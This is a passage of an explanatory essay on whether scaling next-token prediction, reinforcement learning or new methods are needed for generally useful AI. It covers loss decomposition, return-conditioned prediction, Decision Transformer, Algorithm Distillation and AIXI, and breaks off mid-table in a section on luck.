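# Does generally useful AI need more than scale? Next-token prediction, reinforcement learning and the limits of scaling

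## How language models are trained, and what scaling them means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it further by other means, mainly reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries things and receives a score for the results.

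Few people expected next-token prediction to produce systems this capable. The philosopher Rothschild (2024) recalls in *Language and Thought* that one might have guessed such a system would pick up some grammar and stay roughly on topic, but its jokes and complex reasoning shocked people inside and outside the field. Researchers now disagree about how much further the same method can go. Some think that larger predictors, trained on more text, would eventually do nearly any intellectual job. Others think that prediction must be supplemented with reinforcement learning (RL), or with some method that nobody has invented yet.

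### Prediction and its loss

Suppose a model is given the unfinished sentence "For breakfast she drank a cup of" and assigns "coffee" a probability of 0.7, and "tea", "milk" and "water" 0.1 each. (The numbers are made up, and a real model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.) The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In the training text that token is "tea", so the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. It would have been only −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, for "coffee". The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make "tea" more likely in that context, and repeats the process for up to trillions of tokens. The average penalty is called the *cross-entropy loss*, and pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, aims to reduce it.

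Some of that loss will never go away. Suppose that writers who begin the sentence this way in fact go on with coffee 50% of the time, tea 30%, milk 10% and water 10%. A model that outputs exactly those probabilities still pays 1.17 on average, because nothing in the seven words settles which drink it was. This is the *entropy* of the text. The model above, which overrates coffee, pays 1.33 on average. The difference, 0.16, is its *excess loss*. In general, with X for the context, Y for the next token, p for the true probabilities and q for the model's:

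L(q) = H(Y | X) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The first term is the entropy. The second is the excess loss, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when the two match. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that the entropy term is the loss of the best possible predictor. A *perfect predictor* is therefore a model with zero excess loss. Its probabilities are exactly right, but it still cannot predict with certainty which token comes next.

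This is a stricter standard than calibration, which only requires that events given a 5% probability occur 5% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a model that ignores the context and always outputs each token's overall frequency in the language as its probability. Such a model is fully calibrated but nearly useless, and it has excess loss because it ignores the information in the context.

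The entropy also depends on how much text the predictor can see. If an earlier page mentions that the woman has given up caffeine, coffee becomes less likely and some of the uncertainty disappears. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a separate entropy for each length of context, and it falls as the context grows. So the part of the loss that no predictor can remove depends on how much context is available.

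Nobody can tell from a model's loss alone how much of it comes from each of the two parts. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that even for a single word, one would have to ask humans how predictable it was. Researchers instead estimate the floor by extrapolating from the losses of models of different sizes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this on web text from August 2026. A small public model with 14 million parameters had a loss of about 0.915 nats per byte (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and a byte is roughly one English character). One with 9.7 billion parameters had a loss of 0.446. Their best estimate of the floor is 0.317, but anything from 0.260 to 0.334 remained plausible. The upper end of that range is the lowest loss any model had achieved on that text. The larger model's excess loss could therefore be anything from about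 0.11 to 0.19.

To *scale* a predictor is to give it more parameters, more training text and more computation. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes growth from models with millions of parameters and billions of training tokens in the days of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to around a trillion parameters and trillions of tokens. Loss falls fairly predictably as predictors are scaled up, following approximate power laws. Cagnetta and colleagues theorise that this is partly because more data lets a model use words further back in the text, though they tested the theory on only two small collections of writing. Scaling a predictor at a fixed context length can shrink only the excess loss, and the claim that this brings the abilities people want needs its own argument.

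### Learning from reward

In an RL problem, the system learns from rewards instead of copying text. For example, a cleaning robot might have three dirty rooms to clean and enough battery for two. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, meaning which rooms are still dirty and how much charge is left. Its possible *actions* are to clean the next room or to go and recharge. Its *reward* is 1 for each room cleaned, 0 for recharging and −10 for running out of charge. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or gives each action a probability, in every state. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run.

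A policy of always cleaning earns 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. A policy of recharging after the first room earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. At the second step, recharging earns 0 and cleaning earns 1, so a robot that considered only the immediate reward would make the wrong choice. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) use s, a and r for state, action and reward, and π for the policy. They also add a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

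The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, each action is a token, and the policy is the model itself, because its next-token probabilities are also a rule for choosing tokens. The reward usually comes after the answer is complete. The same network can therefore serve as both a predictor and a policy, and the two kinds of training differ in where the correction comes from.

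In pretraining, the model is corrected at every token. A 500-token textbook proof provides 500 corrections, each specifying the token that a human wrote at that point. The model always predicts from the human's preceding words, never from its own earlier mistakes. In RL, the model writes its own 500-token proof and a checker returns a single score for the whole thing, such as 1 or 0. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes this as guess-and-check. The model produces one or more guesses, a reward function evaluates them, and the model is trained on those guesses with a next-token loss that weights each one by its reward. This makes a successful guess more likely as a whole, including any poor steps in it.

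RL provides much less training signal than pretraining, but the signal is based on what the model did, and nobody needs to have already written a good answer. The model must sometimes produce a good answer itself, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL for language models, warns that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

### The training sequence

Developers now combine both kinds of feedback, usually in the following order.

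Pretraining comes first and produces a *base model*. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this stage gives the model broad knowledge of the world but not a tendency to follow instructions. A base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with more quiz questions, since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Many developers then add *mid-training*, which is still next-token prediction but on curated text heavy in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens and its purpose as preparing the model for RL.

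The next stage is *instruction tuning*, also known as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, often written by people. The loss is the same as before, but it counts only the answer's tokens. This works well for many purposes, but it requires someone to be able to write down the right response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that safety, politeness and tone are hard to specify this way because no single response is the correct one.

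*RL from human feedback* (RLHF) addresses this by asking people to compare answers instead of writing them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. RL then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to tune InstructGPT to follow instructions, before ChatGPT brought the approach to the general public in November 2022 (*From BERT to Frontier Agents*, 2026).

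In *RL with verifiable rewards*, an automatic check replaces the reward model. The check may compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a program against a test suite. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to revise their approach until something works, which looks to humans like reasoning.

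The last item, *inference-time compute*, is the computation a model uses while answering, for example on a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. Unlike training, it does not change the model's weights. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that longer reasoning could raise scores in mathematics and coding. Inference-time compute still depends on training, because a model has to learn how to use the extra tokens.

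In practice, projects deviate from this order. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning when they work with verifiable rewards. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, treats fine-tuning and RL as tools to use as needed. After the RL stage, the models were fine-tuned again to close gaps found in evaluations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent gains had come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining) and from extra computation at the time of use. Karpathy, again as quoted by Willison, says that RL with verifiable rewards took up computation originally meant for pretraining, so the models of 2025 were similar in size to their predecessors but had much longer RL runs. But Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, still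 calls pretraining the required foundation for everything else.

### Three claims about scaling

People now speak of scaling RL and scaling inference as well as scaling pretraining, and this makes it easy to run three different claims together:

- Scale alone is enough. More parameters, data and computation for next-token prediction, with no other training method, would produce generally useful AI.
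- Scale plus the methods now in use is enough. Larger predictors, together with more RL and more inference-time compute, would get there without any fundamentally new idea.
- Something not yet invented is needed. No feasible enlargement of current methods would get there.

If scale alone is enough, then scale plus current methods is also enough, unless the added methods do harm. The claim that something new is needed contradicts both views. There are therefore two separate disputes, one about whether next-token prediction needs RL and other current methods, and one about whether all current methods together fall short. Evidence on one may have little bearing on the other. For example, when a recent model beats an old record, that supports the view that scale plus current methods can achieve a lot. It is much weaker support for scale alone, because the model almost certainly went through a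 good deal of RL.

The answer also depends on whether "enough" means enough in principle or enough at a price someone could pay. Someone could consistently believe that a sufficiently large predictor would do everything and that nobody will ever be able to afford it or find enough text to train it.

Some methods resemble both pretraining and RL. Li and colleagues have a model reason about a passage of ordinary web text and then guess the next sentence. A second model gives a reward of 1 if the guess means the same as the real continuation and 0 otherwise. The text is the kind used in pretraining and the task is still prediction, but the model learns from its own scored attempts, so the method belongs with RL and not with scale alone.

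### What "generally useful" asks for

Assessing any of the three claims requires some idea of what counts as generally useful AI. Three requirements matter most here, and a system could meet one while failing another.

The most familiar is breadth. The International AI Safety Report defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Rothschild sets a more demanding standard, which is reasoning that combines several domains (other people's goals, locations, quantities) in a single inference. He argues that language models already do this to a substantial degree, even if less well than humans in some respects.

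Reliability is also a problem. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the same international report, relays its finding that systems that excel in complex contexts can still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Small failure rates add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step task without error only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never catches them.

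The remaining requirement is the ability to learn a new job. A new bookkeeper stops making some of her early mistakes within a few months because she has come to know the firm's clients, its odd conventions and her own blind spots. A language model can learn some of this from documents and corrections placed in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*, and its effects last only as long as the material stays in the input. *Continual learning* would mean lasting improvement from experience after deployment. None of the training stages described above provides this, because they all end before the model is deployed.

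## The argument that a perfect next-word predictor is a perfect reinforcement learner

Making a predictor larger reduces its excess loss, so what scale could achieve depends partly on what a predictor with no excess loss would be able to do. One argument concludes that such a predictor could act as well as an ideal RL system, even if nobody ever trained it on a reward. In its strongest form it goes like this:

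1. People write down what they thought, what they did and how it turned out, so text carries traces of thinking, of acting and of the world's responses.
2. A perfect predictor gives the right probability to every next token, including tokens that depend on a calculation, a plan or an outside event. To do so it must capture whatever produced the text, as far as the text reveals it.
3. It therefore has the right probabilities for what someone would do in a given situation and for what would happen next.
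4. Many records also show how well things went. Given a situation and a good result, the predictor can supply the actions that tend to accompany that result.
5. Some records show a learner improving with practice. Predicting those records correctly means improving at the same rate, with no change to the weights.
6. Anyone who can obtain the actions that lead to the highest return, and carry them out, already has the behaviour that RL tries to produce.

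Supporters have mostly defended the first three steps in plain words, and the rest with mathematics and small experiments.

### What perfect prediction would require

The online essay *The Limit of Language Models* contains a very simple version of the argument. "Dogs are mammals" is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Language therefore models the world, GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) models language, and modelling is transitive, so GPT-3 models the world. The transitivity is doubtful, because a sketch of a blurred photograph can be a good likeness of the photograph and still reveal very little about the person in it.

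*Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021), a post by a member of the research collective EleutherAI, gives a more careful version of the argument. In this version, modelling text perfectly means modelling every process that causes the text, down to the text's "resolution". Text has low resolution when many different states of the world would have led to the same words.

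In the post's example, a model could reproduce Wikipedia's articles from correlations between words alone. It could also represent geese, sunsets and the editors who write about them, or simulate every particle on Earth. All three methods would output the same text, so perfect prediction of Wikipedia does not show which one a model uses. When it must also predict tweets, novels and scientific data, a model of word correlations has to learn them almost from scratch, whereas a model of people can reuse most of what it has. Similarly, a random number generator is enough to model a list of coin flips, but for a high-resolution video of a coin in the air, it may be easier to simulate the coin.

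So a perfect predictor does not necessarily represent the world internally. leogao cares about this for safety reasons, because a model that predicts correctly for the wrong reasons may fail when the world changes. But the RL argument depends only on the predictor's output, so correct probabilities are enough however the model arrives at them.

Text also contains much that nobody had to think up, and *The Limit of Language Models* lists timestamps, log files, databases and experiment records as examples. Given a paper's methods section, a perfect predictor must assign the right probabilities to the results. But the predictor captures only what the text determines. The essay concedes that people know many things they have never written down, and that the whole of human text may be compatible with more than one possible world.

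### The debate over Yudkowsky's post

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a widely read post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argues against the common assumption that a model trained on human text can become only as clever as the humans who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors, with the smaller one first. Whoever wrote the page only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but the predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. Only one pair of primes fits, so the entropy at that point is zero and any uncertainty in the prediction is excess loss. For primes with hundreds of digits, no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

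Yudkowsky grants that real models will not manage this, but argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. He adds that writers may polish a paragraph for hours, while the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Writers also make mistakes, and a model that predicts a particular mistake need not be prone to it.

His most extreme example is a person who makes up nonsense words, the last of which is "mongo". A mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance beforehand would have to understand that person extraordinarily well. The example is weaker than it looks, because a perfect predictor needs to assign 20% only if the preceding text makes the word that likely. Otherwise, the remaining uncertainty is entropy, which even a perfect predictor need not remove.

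Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agreed in a reply that a predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he distinguished two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story will end. The user can ask for the ending directly, or have the model predict how a person would reason about the story step by step and use that person's conclusion. If the second way works better, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. A perfect predictor would gain almost nothing from those steps, but Christiano expects AI to transform the world well before any model gets close to perfect. Whether the second way works better for the models that matter is therefore an empirical question.

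He also doubted that we can infer much about the models from the difficulty of the task they are trained on. For example, if each player in rock-paper-scissors saw the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a program could win a third of its games by choosing moves at random, without learning anything about breaking the encryption.

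Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning. He pointed out that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his helped analyse the particle collisions behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required the friend's brain to have a predictive model of those collisions. In his view, people and language models differ in what they predict and in how their resources are limited. A predictor with limited resources has to economise, and trying to predict people's random slips would waste effort. Knowing what the loss function rewards in principle therefore tells us little about what a trained model will do.

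All three agree about the limiting case, so the exchange supports the claim that a perfect predictor would be extraordinarily capable, though how far it could surpass the people it learned from is harder to say. But we can't tell from the exchange what a model can do while its excess loss is still, say, 0.11 nats per byte.

Another commenter in the thread noted that text often states an outcome before describing the events that produced it, which suggests a way to use a predictor to choose actions. For example, someone could train a predictor on chess records that name the winner at the top, begin a new record by stating that White wins, and play the moves the model predicts for White.

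### Asking for a high return

Suppose the training data consists of logs of an agent at work. Each log is a history h of actions, observations and rewards, in the order a₁ o₁ r₁ a₂ o₂ r₂ and so on. A perfect predictor of these logs gives P(a | h), the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. RL researchers call these probabilities the agent's *behaviour policy*. The predictor also gives the probability of each environment response to the actions that appear in the logs. Chaining these predictions together gives P(R ≥ r | h, a), the probability that the return R reaches a target r if the agent takes action a next and then keeps following its behaviour policy.

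The definition of conditional probability does the rest:

P(a | h, R ≥ r) = P(a | h) × P(R ≥ r | h, a) / P(R ≥ r | h)

Because the denominator is the same for every action, conditioning on a return of at least r weights the logged agent's probability of each action by the chance that the action leads to a return that high.

Suppose someone logged the cleaning robot described earlier while it behaved carelessly. After the first room, it went to recharge in 20% of runs and cleaned another room in the other 80%. When it recharged, it finished all three rooms 90% of the time, for a return of 3. When it cleaned another room first, it recharged before the third room only 5% of the time. All the remaining runs ended with a flat battery and a return of −8.

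A predictor that simply continues the logs will recharge at this point 20% of the time. If a user asks for a return of 3, recharging gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and cleaning gets 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the predictor recharges 0.18/0.22, or about 82%, of the time. If the user keeps asking for that return at every later step, and the outcomes of the robot's actions aren't random, every run will end with a return of 3, because the robot only takes actions that keep that return possible. In some runs, it will clean a second room and then recharge in time.

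Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same formula for an exact return instead of a minimum one, and prove when it gives the best possible policy. They assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, which amounts to a perfect predictor. The theorem then needs three more things:

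- The environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. (The starting state may vary.)
- From every starting state, some of the logged runs achieve the target return.
- The target is the best return achievable from that starting state, and the user lowers it by each reward as it arrives.

Under these assumptions, the conditioned predictor acts optimally. With a little randomness the guarantee weakens. If each step departs from its usual result with probability at most ε, the logs hit the target with probability at least α, and a run lasts H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, then the expected return falls short of the target by at most

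ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Conditioning on success can work badly when outcomes depend on luck. If a task has ten steps, 1% of logged runs reach the target, and each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a surprise, the shortfall is at most 1.02 out of a possible 10. If the chance of a surprise is one in 1,000, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

The formula also extends to several kinds of reward at once. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the target is a list of returns, so a user could specify both how much speed and how much safety they want.

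### Decision Transformer

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) had already trained policies to take a desired return as an input, and shifted the targets towards higher returns as training went on. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) then turned the idea into ordinary sequence prediction with the GPT architecture. They rewrote each logged run as a repeating sequence of three tokens: the return still to come, the state and the action. The model learned to predict the action tokens. To use it, they supplied the starting state and a high target return, had the model predict an action, subtracted the resulting reward from the target, and repeated.

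In the simplest demonstration, the task is to find the shortest path through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step until the goal. The model was trained only on random walks, but when prompted for the highest return, it produced optimal paths. It could learn this from random walks because one that happens to reach the goal in three steps is an example of what to do when three steps are enough.

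The harder tests compared Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading conventional RL method for learning from fixed logs. The first set used four Atari games, scored so that 100 matches a professional player. Decision Transformer beat CQL on Breakout (267.5 against 211.1) and narrowly on Seaquest, came close on Pong, and scored far lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). On simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7 against CQL's 63.9.

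In the most informative test, the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. The training data was 10,000 runs of random actions. Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, CQL 13.3%, and imitation of all the runs 1.6%. Imitation of only the successful runs reached 95.1%, so asking for a high return worked about as well here as discarding the failed runs. We would expect this from the formula, since it only reweights what the logged agent did.

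Filtering does not fully explain Decision Transformer's results, though. On Breakout, where data was scarce, imitating the best tenth of the data scored only 28.5, so Decision Transformer must have learned something useful from the other runs. On Seaquest, Chen and colleagues even obtained returns higher than any in the training data. But the method still struggles to combine good parts of different mediocre runs, which Bista calls its "central limitation".

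### Predicting a learner

Decision Transformer learns a policy but does not improve at a new task with practice. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to make a predictor that does. They ran ordinary RL algorithms on many separate tasks and logged each run in full, from aimless early attempts to competent late ones. They then trained a transformer, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining, to predict each action from the current observation and several earlier attempts at the task.

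This differs from ordinary imitation because the data records a learner improving. Suppose the context shows the learner missing a hidden goal in three attempts and finding it by chance in the fourth. In the log, the learner will probably head more directly for the goal on the fifth attempt. A model that copied the average behaviour in its context would predict more wandering and have a higher loss. To predict the fifth attempt well, the model has to infer what the learner would have picked up from the first four, and so reproduce the improvement as well as the behaviour.

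For the tests, the team froze the weights, set a new task and let the model fill its context with its own attempts. The tasks required exploration. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and receives a reward only at a goal square that it cannot see. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The possible positions of the key and door make 6,561 tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. In Watermaze, the agent sees only images from inside a pool with a hidden platform. In a bandit task, it chooses between ten levers with unknown payouts. The rewarding levers were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in the test.

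The model improved with practice on all of these. It matched RL², a method that uses RL directly to train a network to adapt to new tasks, on the Dark tasks and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. On the bandit it did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, even with the levers switched. An otherwise identical model trained only on expert play failed to learn in most settings. When the researchers gave both models half-competent play to start from in Dark Room, the original model improved to near-optimal play while the expert-trained model stayed near the starting level. The original model learned near-optimally only when its context held at least two to four complete attempts, which supports the explanation that it was inferring the learner's progress.

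The model also needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated, though they performed slightly better in the end. This doesn't mean it had discovered a better way to learn, because the logs it saw made improvement look unusually fast. The original algorithms ran many copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience, but each log covered only one copy. When the team used a single copy, they got a similar speed-up by keeping only every tenth attempt in its log.

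This is direct, small-scale evidence for the fifth step of the argument. Attempts in these tasks last only 20 to 50 moves, and Laskin and colleagues name long tasks as the method's main limitation. Critics doubt that the method could work for months of learning on the job.

### AIXI, prediction combined with planning

In the methods so far, the predictor depends on a demonstrator's actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has no demonstrator and combines an ideal predictor of its environment with an ideal planner.

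The predictor starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, that a lever pays out 90% of the time or that it pays out 10% of the time, and they start with equal weight. One payout raises the weight of the 90% hypothesis to 0.9, so the predicted chance of another payout is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. AIXI does this with infinitely many hypotheses, and the weighted average of their predictions is written ξ (xi).

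This predictor has some excess loss at first, but if the true environment has a starting weight of w, the expected total is at most −ln w, however long the agent runs. For an environment with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly that of a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693 nats.

The planner then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses:

AIXI(h) = the action a with the highest Q*(h, a)

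Here Q*(h, a) is the expected discounted return from taking a and making the best possible choice at every later step, according to ξ.

Several theorems describe how well this agent performs, but they are narrower than the phrase "optimal agent" suggests. AIXI achieves the highest possible average return over all the environments in its class, weighted by how plausible it considers each one. This follows almost directly from its definition as the agent that maximises that average. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) adds that no other agent can do better in every environment in the class.

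Guarantees about the actual environment need more assumptions. If the true environment is among the hypotheses, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, but only for the course of events that its own actions bring about, so it may remain wrong about things it never tries. According to *The New AI*, if some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment in the class, then AIXI learns to do so too. For very broad classes, no policy can. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), agents that maximise return under their beliefs can fail to become optimal even in a weak sense if the class is too general. For example, an agent convinced that a door leads to disaster won't open it, so it won't find out that it was mistaken.

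AIXI's predictions are incomputable, so no computer can run it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls it more a definition than an algorithm.

### Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts itself

AIXI predicts the world and chooses its actions by planning, whereas a language model trained on logs predicts both the world and the actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an account of AIXI, suggested in passing that one could treat the agent's actions as random variables to predict. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) built an agent around a similar idea in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*.

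Their Self-AIXI keeps the same predictor of the environment and adds a second one, written ζ (zeta), for its own behaviour. ζ is a weighted average over many possible policies, and Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards policies that predicted the agent's past actions well. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the return if it then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching through possible futures. By the agent's own estimates, this action is at least as good as the behaviour ζ predicted. ζ is then updated on the choice and predicts slightly better behaviour next time, which raises the standard for the next choice. In this way, self-prediction gradually replaces planning.

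Catt and colleagues prove three main results. All assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

| Result | Further assumptions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI converges to AIXI | Self-AIXI's own policy is among those that ζ considers, and the agent is "sensible off-policy" | On the histories that Self-AIXI generates, the expected gap between its return and the best possible return shrinks to zero, with both returns calculated under ξ |
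| Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI in the true environment | The above, and ξ also becomes accurate about what would happen if AIXI took over | The expected difference between their actual future returns shrinks to zero |
| Self-AIXI learns to act optimally | Some sequence of policies does so throughout the class, and under ξ the policy ζ scores at least about as well as they do | Self-AIXI's return approaches the best possible return |

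Being "sensible off-policy" is a demanding condition. An agent's shortfall after an action is the gap between the best return possible from that point and the return the agent would get. On average, the largest shortfall that any action could lead to at each step may exceed the shortfall after the agent's actual choice only by a factor below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the factor must be below about 1.01. Catt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that Self-AIXI meets the condition apart from some exotic cases. They also have not found an interesting class of environments that satisfies all the assumptions of the last result.

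An invented example shows how it could fail. A reward of 10 lies two steps down a corridor, turning back after one step earns nothing, and staying put earns 1. If ζ gives only a 5% chance that the agent would take the second step, Self-AIXI values the first step at 0.5 and stays put. It would in fact have taken the second step after the first, but because it never takes the first, it never gets the evidence that would correct this prediction. AIXI would plan both steps and collect the reward of 10.

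*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that failures of this general kind exist. For any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, such as Self-AIXI, it constructs a computable environment and a choice of initial weights for which the agent never converges to a planner with an unlimited horizon. The 2023 paper's theorem still stands because it is conditional, but its abstract's unqualified claim that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI is too strong.

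There is little evidence from agents that can actually run. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents in five small environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### Containing a perfect agent and being one

The careless robot shows the difference between a perfect predictor and a perfect agent. After the first room, someone with a perfect predictor of the robot's logs can calculate that recharging leads to an average return of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1.9 if the robot then carries on as usual, and that continuing to clean leads to −7.45. The robot's actual return depends on how they use those predictions to choose its actions.

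| How the robot chooses after the first room | Expected return |
|---|---|
| It samples from the predictor, as a language model does by default | −5.58 |
| It asks for a return of 3 once, then samples as before | 0.20 |
| It takes the action with the higher predicted return once, then samples as before | 1.90 |
| It asks for a return of 3, or plans ahead, at every step | 3.00 |

The predictor is the same in every row and has no excess loss in any of them. Actions sampled from it are exactly as careless as those of the robot that produced its training data, because it predicts that robot accurately. Yet it contains all the information that a perfect agent would need here. The theorems rely on more than prediction to get good actions. AIXI and Self-AIXI both have a step that picks the highest-valued action, and the result about conditioning assumes a user who knows which return to ask for.

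For a robot with two options, the missing step takes one line of code. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so nobody can compare all the plans it might write. To make such a predictor act well, users have to either describe success in the prompt and hope the training text contains enough examples of it, or find a substitute for planning that needs less computation, which is the aim of Self-AIXI.

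## Where the argument fails even for a perfect predictor

The cleaning robot was an easy case because its actions had fixed results, its logs recorded everything it knew, and some logged runs achieved the best possible return. If any of these conditions is missing, a predictor with no excess loss can still choose badly when a user asks it for success. A separate objection is that a predictor of human text will only ever act like a human. Each problem has at least a partial fix, but most fixes add something to prediction.

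### Luck

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. A safe action always returns 5. A risky action returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average return is 1. In the logged data, the agent picked each action half the time. A user who wants the best result on record asks for a return of 10. No safe run ever returned 10, so the conditioning formula gives the safe action a weight of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the risky action 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The predictor therefore always takes the risky action and gets an average return of 1 instead of 5.

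The prediction is correct, because every run that ended with 10 did involve the gamble. But the user needed to know which action leads to good results, and the prediction only identifies the action that preceded them. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that selecting the successful runs discards all the gambles that failed, so the gamble always wins in the runs that remain, unlike in the environment itself. More data cannot help, since the conditional probabilities are already right. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while one of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages -2.5. A policy that copies the runs ending in 1 chooses that gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is -0.17.

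Asking for a lower return sometimes works. In the first example, the predictor always chooses the safe action if the user asks for exactly 5. But the user would have to know in advance that 5 is the highest average available, and in some cases no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct such a case. For example, suppose a good action returns 1 in 99% of attempts, a bad action returns 1 in 1% of attempts, and both otherwise return 0. The logged agent took the good action 1% of the time and the bad action 99% of the time. Asking for a return of 1 gives both actions the same weight, 0.01 × 0.99, so the predictor picks the good one half the time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.99. Asking for 0, the only other return in the logs, gives an even lower average.

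Paster and colleagues prove exactly which goals a conditioned predictor can reliably reach. Learning that a run reached the goal must not change the probability of any response from the environment:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

A return of 5 passes this test because the safe action yields 5 whether or not we know how the run ended. A return of 10 fails it because knowing that the run ended with 10 raises the gamble's chance of success from 10% to 100%.

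The simplest repair, which also helped the cleaning robot, is to predict the average return of each action, here 5 and 1, and take the action with the higher one. This adds a very small planner to the predictor. Longer tasks need a better planner, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a problem called predictor-policy incoherence. When the data mixes a few expert runs with many incompetent ones, an action that an expert would take can be evidence of a bad outcome. Suppose that 5% of the chess players who sacrifice their queen in a certain position know the winning follow-up, and the rest lose. The predictor correctly gives the sacrifice a 5% chance of winning, so a planner that looks only one move ahead rejects it. A planner must also search the later moves to find that the sacrifice wins.

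Paster and colleagues propose another fix, ESPER, which keeps the conditioning but changes what the user asks for. ESPER sorts the logged runs into groups whose members differ only in luck, and labels each run with its group's average return. In the first example, every safe run would get the label 5 and every risky run the label 1, including the runs that won. A user who asks for the highest label then gets the safe action.

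It is hard to find the groups without knowing which events were luck. ESPER trains one network to assign runs to groups and a second to predict the environment's responses with the help of those groups. Training penalizes the first network whenever its groups improve the second network's predictions, so it learns to leave out information about luck. The first network must also keep enough information to predict the agent's actions, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by putting every run in the same group.

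The team compared ESPER with ordinary return-conditioning and with CQL, the conventional RL method from the Decision Transformer tests. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Asking for a high return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
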